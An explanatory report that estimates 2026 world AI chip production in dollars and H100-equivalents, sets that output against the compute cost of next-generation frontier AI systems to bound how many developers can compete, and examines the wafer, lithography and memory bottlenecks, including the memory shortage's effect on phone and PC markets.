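# Annual world production of AI chips and the cost of next-generation frontier AI systems

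## What is being compared, and why it matters

AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. The world makes a limited number each year, and each generation of the most capable AI systems needs more than the last. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train systems at or near the highest current capability. Dividing a year's chip output by the number of chips needed for one next-generation system gives a rough upper limit on how many frontier developers there can be.

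Chip production would limit how many frontier systems could be built in a year even if every company had unlimited money. If one system takes a fifth of the chips made in a year, at most five companies can build one that year, and a sixth could do so only by outbidding one of the five. Higher prices eventually lead to more chips, but a new fabrication plant takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so bidding hardly changes how many chips are made in any one year.

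The number of frontier AI developers matters to the public as well as to investors. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, rates that risk as significantly higher with one frontier project than with several. Forethought expects the number of projects to fall and lists rising costs first among its reasons. In its view, frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly because the upfront cost is enormous and each extra customer costs little to serve. A chip shortage would be a separate cause, which raising more capital would not fix.

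The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more optimistic about chip supply. It calls the constraints on production significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, provided that investment continues. This is partly because a big company can keep growing by acquiring a larger share of existing chips. The report cites an estimate that a single company owns between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. But growth of this kind leaves fewer chips for other developers, and if one company owns 40 percent, at most one other can own as many.

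### Training, inference and the units of compute

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, and using it takes a vast number of multiplications and additions on those numbers. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small cores can do many of them at once. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the gain in speed over ordinary processors at several orders of magnitude. The industry calls both this computing capacity and the calculation it performs "compute".

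Training sets the numbers in the model and can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Each answer takes little computing power, but the total grows with the number of questions. Training and inference compete for much the same chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. It also found that, within research and development in 2024, experiments used more computing power than the final training runs did. A company with only enough chips for one final run could therefore neither do the experiments needed to decide what to train nor run the finished model for users.

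One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speeds in FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers. If we assume for illustration that chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, one H100 performs about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in a year. A run of Grok 4's size would then need 20,000 H100s for a year, or 80,000 for three months.

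Specifying 8-bit numbers matters because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, so the same run in 16-bit arithmetic would need about twice as many H100s. Any comparison between chips therefore has to use one number format. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of compute equal to the peak 8-bit speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100e by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so one million TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e.

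This unit measures the theoretical performance of chips. Real performance also depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with neighbouring chips, and inference depends heavily on both. The unit can therefore miss large changes in what chips can do in practice. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that over one year, the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times, while its capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times.

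Dollars are the other natural unit. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, yet the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A rise in the dollar value of output is therefore a poor measure of growth in compute unless we know which chips the money bought. Dollar figures also differ in what they cover. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites an estimate that a complete server with eight H100s costs about 38 percent more than the eight chips alone, and the building, power supply and cooling add to that. Dividing total chip output, valued at chip prices, by what one developer needs, valued at data-centre prices, will therefore underestimate how many developers the output could supply.

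### Flow and stock

Annual production is a flow, the number of AI chips delivered in one year. The installed stock is all the AI chips in use at one moment, including those from earlier years. In an invented example, the world starts a year with 10 million H100e in use, receives 20 million more and ends with 30 million. One developer starts with 1 million and ends with 4 million. Its share of the stock rises from 10 percent to 13 percent, but it takes 3 million of the 20 million new H100e, or 15 percent of the flow. A developer that grows faster than the world always takes a larger share of the flow than it held of the stock at the start of the year.

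When production grows quickly, a year's production soon makes up most of the stock. If output multiplies by g each year and this year's output is P, total output to date is P + P/g + P/g² + … = P × g/(g − 1), so this year's share is 1 − 1/g. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that steady rate, 60 percent of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old and only about 6 percent is more than three years old, so the uncertain lifespan of chips, which Epoch AI puts at three to six years, barely affects estimates of the stock.

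Because chips take time to install, fewer are running than have been sold. Cumulative sales had reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were running if chips take a quarter of a year to go from delivery into operation, or about 12 million if they take half a year.

### From design to AI developer

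A designer, such as Nvidia or Google, designs the chip but rarely manufactures it. A foundry makes the processor, and for nearly all leading AI chips that foundry is the Taiwanese company TSMC. Memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, a fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor and is the most expensive part of the chip. A packager then joins the processor and memory into one unit. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Toolmakers equip the factories, above all the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Cloud companies buy the finished chips, usually in servers, install them in data centres and rent them out, often at a price per GPU-hour. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. The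 last link in the chain is the AI developer, which may belong to a hyperscaler, as Google DeepMind does, or rent nearly all its computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The comparison is therefore based on the compute a developer uses, whoever owns it.

Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and spending more does little to make up for a missing part. Akimitsu (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that a rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a material accounts for 1 percent of the cost of a chip and doubles in price, the chip costs 1 percent more, and buyers will hardly notice. If the material is unobtainable, the chip cannot be made at any price, so a shortage of a cheap input can disrupt supply as much as a shortage of an expensive one.

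### The inequality

The comparison comes down to one line:

N ≤ f × P / C

N is the number of frontier developers that can build a next-generation system in a given year. P is annual production, f is the share of it available to frontier developers as a group, and C is the amount one of them must add that year. If each of N developers adds at least C, together they add at least N × C, which cannot exceed the group's share of production, f × P. In another invented example, if the world makes 20 million H100e, frontier developers can get 40 percent of them, and each needs 2 million, then N is at most 4, whereas leaving out f would give a limit of 10.

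C counts only the chips a developer must add, not the total its next system needs. An established developer can use chips it already has for that system, while a newcomer has to obtain the whole amount, so C is larger for a newcomer. The formula also treats all developers as equal in size. If the leader takes three times what it needs, fewer chips remain for the others, and the true number falls below the limit.

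Frontier developers can also take over existing chips, which loosens the limit somewhat. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre of about 300,000 H100e, and so gained compute that did not come out of that year's production. Compute headroom is the share of world AI compute that frontier developers do not yet use and could still take over. Epoch AI judges that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, though it calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. Headroom helps for a while but can run out, and since new chips make up most of the stock, P remains the main term.

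The least settled quantity is f, because it depends on who is willing to pay. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 and would take as much as 40 to 50 percent in 2027. A larger f allows more developers if C stays the same. But if f rises because two companies are each buying more, and rivals must match them to stay at the frontier, C also rises, and N may not.

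### Three meanings of C

People who discuss what a frontier system costs may have any of three quantities in mind.

The final-run cost is the cost of the chip time used in the one training run that produces a model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) projected that this cost would pass a billion dollars for the largest runs by 2027. It includes only the share of the chips' working life that the run uses. For example, 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, roughly what Nvidia has earned per chip on the H100's generation, cost $2.5 billion to buy. If they last four years, a three-month run on all of them uses a sixteenth of their life and has a final-run cost of about $156 million, but the developer still needs all 100,000 chips at once.

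A developer's yearly compute bill is what it spends on compute for research, training and serving users. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

The hardware purchase cost is the upfront price of the chips and data centres that a developer uses. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. Forethought writes that future data centres could cost hundreds of billions.

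The result of dividing the same supply of chips by C varies by a factor of several hundred, depending on whether C is a billion dollars, fifty billion or a few hundred billion. Since P counts newly made chips, C in the inequality has to count the new chips that one developer adds, either in H100e or at their purchase price. The yearly compute bill is not directly comparable with P, because rent covers old chips as well as new ones, along with electricity and the cloud company's profit. The cost of the final training run is the least suitable measure, because one developer can do many runs at once. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) at the same time, so dividing world output by the cost of a run gives a number of runs, not a number of companies.

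## How much AI chip hardware the world produces each year

Chip designers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so any figure for annual production, P, relies on company accounts plus estimates of prices and market shares. For 2026, this method gives a world output of roughly $370–440 billion at the prices buyers pay, or around 30 to 35 million H100e. The dollar figure is about twice that of 2025. Nvidia makes up nearly four-fifths of the dollar total and its accounts are the most informative, so the estimate starts with Nvidia.

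### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. That revenue was up 21 percent from the previous quarter, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). These growth rates give revenue for the previous quarter and for the same quarter a year earlier, and we estimate the two quarters in between by assuming steady growth of about 20 percent a quarter.

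| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | $51 billion | Yearly growth rate |
| November 2025–January 2026 | about $62 billion | Interpolation |
| February–April 2026 | about $74 billion | Interpolation |
| May–July 2026 | $89 billion | Quarterly growth rate |
| August–October 2026 | $107.6 billion | Company accounts |
| November 2026–January 2027 | about $121 billion | Company forecast |

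The last row is an estimate based on Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in total revenue, assuming that data centres again bring in 93 percent of it. Nvidia's fiscal year runs from February to January, close enough to the calendar year to stand in for it. The last four rows total about $390 billion, and the four quarters to October 2026, which don't rely on a forecast, total about $330 billion.

Only part of this revenue comes from chips. Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into compute and networking, which covers the cables, switches and other parts that link chips together. Epoch AI estimates that compute has made up 80 to 85 percent of data-centre revenue in recent years. In the nine months to October 2025, it was $111.0 billion out of $131.4 billion. Compute also includes ordinary processors, some server components and a little software and cloud rental, though software and cloud brought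 in only about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024. Applying the 80 to 85 percent share to $390 billion, and widening the range to allow for the interpolated and forecast quarters, gives an estimate of $300–340 billion for Nvidia's 2026 chip sales.

### The other designers

Google designs its TPUs but buys most of them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the detailed design and places the manufacturing orders, so Broadcom's accounts show roughly what Google spends. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with $21.7 billion forecast for the fourth. Assuming steady growth to fill in the first two quarters, as with Nvidia, gives about $60 billion for the fiscal year. Broadcom's management has said that custom AI chips make up 65 to 70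 percent of this revenue, which comes to $39–42 billion. The fiscal year ends at the start of November, so moving the window two months later to match the calendar year raises the estimate to about $44–48 billion.

Almost all of that sum used to come from Google. For 2024, Epoch AI subtracted the $987 million that Meta reported spending with Broadcom and attributed the remaining $7–7.5 billion to TPUs. By late 2026 Broadcom was also shipping TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. HSBC expected Google to account for 78 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, or about $35 billion on the figures above. The split doesn't affect the world total, because all of these are AI chips.

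Forecasts of unit numbers imply somewhat higher figures. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, forecasts production of about 4 million TPUs in 2026. At $12,000 each, the TPUs alone would cost $48 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, up about 65 percent from the quarter before. Reaching 4 million for the calendar year looks ambitious, because suppliers would have to deliver some 2.6 million in the last five months, about twice the third-quarter pace.

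Estimating Amazon's production requires a different approach, because the company designs Trainium for its own data centres and has no chip sales to report. In February 2026 it disclosed that it had more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million of them arrived during 2025, and cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each costs Amazon about $4,000. If Amazon kept adding chips at its late-2025 pace of about 325,000 a quarter, it would spend about $5 billion on them in 2026, or $10 billion at double that pace.

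Like Nvidia, AMD sells AI chips on the open market, but it reports their revenue together with that of its server processors. It disclosed AI chip sales of more than $5 billion for 2024, and Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply about $7 billion. Sales in 2026 would total about $9 billion if they continued at the pace of late 2025, or about $14 billion if they doubled from the 2025 total.

Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, the main Chinese designer, relies on outside analysts, whose figures differ widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department projected only 200,000, though the lower figure may leave out chips made with imported parts. Epoch AI favours the higher figure, which comes to $15 billion at the prices it assumes. Its estimate for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is more reliable because the company publishes unit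 sales. Cambricon sold about 110,000 data-centre chips in 2025, at an average price of $8,500. If Huawei doubled production of its better chip in 2026 and Cambricon met a reported target of 500,000 chips, the two companies would sell about $30 billion worth of chips that year.

### The total for 2026

| Designer or supplier | 2026 output at buyers' prices (estimate) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, without networking | $300–340 billion |
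| Broadcom's custom chips, mostly TPUs | $40–48 billion |
| Huawei and Cambricon | $15–30 billion |
| AMD | $9–14 billion |
| Amazon | $5–10 billion |
| Total | about $370–440 billion |

The same method gives about $200 billion for 2025. The market research firm IDC put investment in AI infrastructure that year at $318 billion, a figure that Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes from the *New York Times*. Infrastructure includes more than chips, so IDC's total should be larger, and a chip share of a little over 60 percent is plausible.

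Most of the uncertainty about 2026 comes from Nvidia. An error of five percentage points in networking's share of its data-centre revenue would move the total by $20 billion, about as much as AMD and Amazon contribute together. Counting all of that revenue as chips would give a total of $460–490 billion, and it is often unclear whether published totals include networking. Broadcom's split between chips and networking may also have shifted, since the 65 to 70 percent range comes mainly from statements from earlier years. The Chinese figure depends on prices that few outsiders can check.

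The count leaves out some chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that the Taiwanese company MediaTek has become a second supplier of TPUs. Broadcom's accounts do not include MediaTek's sales. The count also omits Microsoft's in-house Maia chip, Intel's Gaudi line and specialised designs from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks the designers it leaves out probably account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power.

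### From dollars to chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips Nvidia sells each quarter by dividing revenue by the average price of a chip. It first splits compute revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about how fast each generation is selling. It then divides each model's revenue by a price estimated from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by Nvidia.

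Chip prices are hard to determine because Nvidia sells some chips singly and others inside complete servers. Its most popular product of 2025 was the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet holding 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis put the cabinet's price at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU. In March 2024, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had quoted $30,000–40,000 for the GPU by itself. The cabinet's price also covers networking and some components from other companies. Epoch AI estimates compute revenue at $33,000–42,000 per GPU.

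Epoch AI's estimates can be tested against a rare disclosure by Huang, who said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the following generation, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Both estimates are within a fifth of Huang's figures, even though the model uses only revenue and second-hand prices. The Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent too low, either because the assumed price is too high or because the model assigns some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. For AMD, Epoch AI uses the same procedure but must first guess how much of the data-centre revenue came from AI chips.

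No market price exists for a chip that Google has made for itself, so Epoch AI builds one up from components. It adds the cost of the processor, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging, and the circuit board and testing. To this it applies Broadcom's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs:

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

At a margin of 60 percent, Broadcom sells a chip that costs it $1,000 for $2,500. Epoch AI estimates that a TPUv7 costs $4,600–5,500 to produce and, assuming a margin of 50 to 65 percent, sells for about $12,000. To estimate the number of chips, it divides Google's spending in a quarter by the average price of the TPU models in production that quarter.

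Before Amazon disclosed its total, Epoch AI had only indirect evidence of how many Trainium chips there were. It used satellite images and company statements to estimate how many were in two large data centres that Amazon had built for Anthropic, then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. This gave a total of about 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it cut the estimate to 1.4 million after Amazon's disclosure. The *Changelog* also describes a January 2026 revision that raised the estimated computing power of TPUs by 36 percent but their cost by less than 3 percent. Epoch AI made this change because it had concluded that Google switched to newer, faster chips sooner than previously thought.

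Those two corrections show roughly how far off the figures can be. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals span about a factor of two, or 1.5 times in either direction from the central value, but the intervals for Nvidia are narrower. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's central estimate for the B300, the later version of Blackwell, is 541,000 chips, with a range of 461,000 to 638,000. The range for the TPUv7 in the same quarter is 24,000 to 78,000. Because Nvidia supplies most of the world's compute, the total is more reliable than the typical entry in the dataset.

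### Which price to use

The dollar estimate uses the prices that buyers pay chip suppliers. In the values that Epoch AI uses, the price of the same amount of computing power differs enormously from chip to chip.

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
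| AMD MI350X | $23,500 | 2.33 | $10,100 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,100 |
| Google TPUv7 | $11,700 | 2.33 | $5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

Nvidia's customers pay about three times as much as Google does for the same computing power, and most of the difference is Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's reported gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 percent for the quarter to October 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, or $2,500 per H100e. The TPUv7 costs nearly as much to make, at about $2,200 per H100e.

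Nvidia's 2026 output is worth about $320 billion at the prices buyers pay and about $80 billion at manufacturing cost. For Broadcom's custom chips, the figures are about $45 billion and $18 billion. Manufacturing cost is the better guide to how much factory work goes into the chips, because a total at buyers' prices also depends on Nvidia's pricing power. If Nvidia halved its prices, the value of world output at buyers' prices would fall by about 40 percent even though factories made just as many chips.

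Measuring production in dollars also understates the importance of in-house chips. In the third quarter of 2025, after correcting Amazon's volumes, Google's TPUs made up about 21 percent of the computing power covered by Epoch AI's figures but only 7 percent of the spending. Nvidia's shares were 64 and 79 percent. At Nvidia's average price per H100e that quarter, the TPUs would have been worth $13 billion, not $3.6 billion. This affects the comparison with the cost of a frontier system, because a developer that runs on TPUs bought at Google's price gets about three times as much compute per dollar as one that buys Blackwell chips. A count of developers based on dollars would therefore depend on whose chips each of them used.

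Outside buyers pay more for TPUs than Google does. According to Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, Anthropic agreed to buy about 400,000 TPUv7 chips directly from Broadcom for about $10 billion. That is about $25,000 per chip, roughly double what Google pays, though some of the difference may be for equipment sold with the chips. Epoch AI plans to adjust the TPU prices it uses as such sales grow, which could raise its dollar totals for Google's chips even if production did not increase.

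The full cost of a data centre is higher still. Broadcom closed $35 billion of financing in June 2026 for one gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. A gigawatt can power between half a million and a million TPUv7 chips, depending on how much of the electricity goes to cooling and other equipment. At Google's price, those chips would cost $6–12 billion, between a sixth and a third of the financing, although the financing may not exactly match the site's cost.

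### Output in H100e

Counting in H100e avoids these problems because the unit ignores price. Cumulative sales since 2022 reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives an older figure of more than 15 million, which still circulates. That figure dates from January 2026, when the Nvidia data ran only through October 2025.

Sales accelerated through 2025. Epoch AI's figures, with the corrected volumes for Amazon, are about 2.6 million H100e in the first quarter, 2.9 million in the second and 3.7 million in the third. For the fourth quarter, Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same unit, lists 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei, a total of 4.5 million. Sales for the year were nearly 14 million, about two-thirds of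 everything sold by the end of 2025.

No total for 2026 has been published yet, but there are two ways to estimate it. One is to assume that recent growth continues. Production grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Multiplying the 2025 total by 2.5 gives 34 million H100e. The other is to divide each supplier's estimated 2026 revenue by its price per H100e. Nvidia's $320 billion corresponds to 19–22 million H100e at the prices of its two main Blackwell chips, Broadcom's custom chips add 8–10 million at the TPUv7's price, and AMD, Amazon and the Chinese designers add 2–4 million, for a total of 29–36 million.

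The agreement between the two calculations supports the estimate but is not conclusive, because both rely on Epoch AI's estimates of 2025 prices. If more expensive memory raised chip prices during 2026, the same revenue would represent less computing power. Epoch AI also sees some signs of slower growth, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of July. An estimate of 30–35 million H100e for 2026 production is reasonable, and would bring cumulative sales to 50–55 million by the end of the year.

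### Why compute grows faster than spending

Spending on AI chips roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026, while the computing power sold grew by about two and a half times. Computing power grew faster mainly because each new generation of chips provides more of it per dollar. A B200 costs about one and a half times as much as an H100 and is two and a half times as fast. The effect is clearest in Nvidia's sales during the switch from Hopper to Blackwell. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the value of its chips in Epoch AI's dataset rose 1.7 times, from $23 billion to $39 billion, while their computing power rose 2.9 times. The average price of an H100e from Nvidia fell from about $28,000 to $17,000 within a year.

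The world average price per H100e also falls as production shifts from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs, which cost about a third as much per H100e. In Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026, TPU deliveries doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100e, about twice what Google had received in the last three months of 2025. The number of chips rose by only 65 percent, but a larger share of them were faster models.

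The price per H100e does not fall steadily, and it can rise within a single generation. The B300 has the same peak 8-bit speed as the B200 but costs about $6,000 more, largely because it has about 100 gigabytes more high-bandwidth memory. It therefore costs more per H100e, yet it made up about two-thirds of Blackwell sales within months of its launch. Extra memory lets a chip hold larger models and serve more users at once, which H100e do not measure.

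## The manufacturing steps that limit output

In 2026, demand exceeds supply for lithography machines, processor wafers, memory and packaging, but only the worst shortage at any moment determines world AI chip production.

### Why output follows the scarcest step

Each chip needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Nvidia's B300, for example, needs two processor dies, eight stacks of HBM and one package. (A die is a single piece of patterned silicon, cut from a larger disc called a wafer.) The number of chips, Q, is therefore

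Q = min(W/w, M/m, K/k)

where W, M and K are the year's supplies of processor wafers, memory and packaging, and w, m and k are the amounts that one chip needs. Suppose there are enough wafers for 10 million chips, enough packaging for 9 million and enough memory for 7 million. Output is 7 million. Adding 20 percent more packaging changes nothing, while adding 20 percent more memory raises output to 8.4 million. Doubling the memory raises output only to 9 million, because packaging then runs out.

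Companies can partly work around a memory shortage by storing finished processors until memory is available or by designing chips with less memory. But stored processors are only useful if the memory eventually arrives, and chips with less memory are worse at inference.

Manufacturers also invest in expanding whatever is scarce. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that the company moves spending between wafer production and packaging according to where the bottleneck is. This tends to bring the capacities of the different steps closer together, so when one shortage eases, another step soon limits output.

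### Lithography machines

Production starts with a blank silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of the circuit onto the wafer, other machines etch the pattern or deposit material, and the factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. The finest layers need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Memory makers use these machines too, so they compete with processor makers for them.

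ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Both increases together would put capacity 69 percent above the 2026 level. But in October 2026 ASML said that its planned capacity for both years would not fully meet demand (Evertiq 2026, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*). The company is studying a further expansion. Its quarterly sales had just reached a record €11.7 billion, and its net income had risen to €4.96 billion from €2.92 billion a quarter earlier (Nordqvist 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

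A shortage of new machines has little effect on this year's chip output, because existing machines keep running, but it limits output in later years by leaving new factories partly empty. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Wei said TSMC was short of equipment for advanced chips and that toolmakers blamed a lack of components from their own suppliers. A month later TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion, because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. Both statements can be true if TSMC ordered early enough to receive its machines before most other buyers, who would then bear most of the shortage.

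### Processor wafers

The foundry makes processors on blank wafers. It names each generation of its process after a length, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometres, though the number no longer matches any dimension on the chip. Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient circuits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a refined 5-nanometre process, while their successor, Rubin, and Amazon's Trainium3 use 3-nanometre processes. AI chip designers are therefore moving onto production lines that already make processors for phones and laptops.

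TSMC does not give monthly wafer output for each process in its investor calls, so the usual figures come from the trade press. *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026), citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity reached 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. That is about 2 million wafers a year, which the report describes as too little to meet demand. AI chips get only part of this capacity. Supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) say that Nvidia and Apple hold most of TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity.

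TSMC's own statements cover its plans in more detail. 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report with a transcript of the October 2026 investor call, gives dates for four new 3-nanometre factories:

| New 3-nanometre factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, United States | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (additional) | First half of 2028 |
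| Japan | 2028 |

TSMC is expanding its 3-nanometre process this late, which is unusual because it normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target. It is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, which adds wafers sooner than a new building would but leaves less capacity for 5-nanometre chips. TSMC expects its yearly capacity for 2-nanometre chips to more than double in 2027.

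Customers have few alternatives. Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors, but according to Sohail, only 60 percent of the dies made with Samsung's 2-nanometre process work. Changing foundry is also slow, because a customer must design its chip for a particular process. Wei said it takes about five years to go from choosing a technology to high-volume production.

In late 2025 TSMC's chief executive, Wei, called wafer capacity at 7 nanometres and below "about three times short" of what was needed, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *TSMC Flags Severe Capacity Gap as AI Workloads Outpace Advanced-Node Supply* (2025). In July 2026 a Deutsche Bank analyst said that he and others assumed demand for 3-nanometre and smaller processes was 30 to 50 percent above supply, and asked whether the gap was much larger. Wei declined to give a number but called it "very big". *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*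 (郑, 2026) reports that by October he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

These statements probably overstate how many chips buyers would take. Wei discounts customers' forecasts. He believes each customer, but says that "all the truth together is not a truth", presumably because rivals plan to win the same business. TSMC therefore checks the progress of data-centre buildings and racks before committing to new capacity. A threefold shortfall in requested wafers does not mean that data centres could run three times as many chips.

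### High-bandwidth memory

Memory makers build high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. They thin the DRAM dies, stack eight or more of them and connect the layers through tiny vertical channels. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do this at scale. If too few finished stacks reach the packaging plant, completed processors have to wait.

HBM also uses about three times as many wafers as the same amount of standard computer memory, according to Micron. IDC (2025) describes wafer allocation as a zero-sum game, in which every wafer used to make HBM for an Nvidia GPU is unavailable for phone and laptop memory. It expected DRAM supply to grow by 16 percent in 2026 and the supply of NAND, the flash memory used for storage, to grow by 17 percent, both below historical norms.

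IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders accounted for about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity by December 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). This share covers the ordinary memory and storage in AI servers as well as HBM. *AI Could Wipe Out Budget Smartphones In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) reports a forecast that AI hardware will take more than 60 percent of DRAM supply in 2027.

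### The memory shortage and its effect on phones and computers

The shortage began in late 2025. By August 2026 the cost of DRAM and NAND had risen by more than 300 percent in a year, to over four times its previous level, according to Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, an IDC analysis. Phone makers passed much of the increase on to buyers or stopped making their cheapest models. IDC's December figures show how far the market has shrunk:

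| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | about 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Smartphones priced below $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Average smartphone price | about $455 | about $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The memory shortage affects cheap phones most because memory makes up a larger part of their cost and their makers earn thin margins. Popal and colleagues report that sales of phones below $100 fell by almost 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while Apple's shipments hardly changed. PCs are affected too, and IDC expects their prices to rise by 15.7 percent in 2027. It expects memory supply to remain limited through 2027, with new capacity going first to AI and servers, and to ease only in the second half of 2028.

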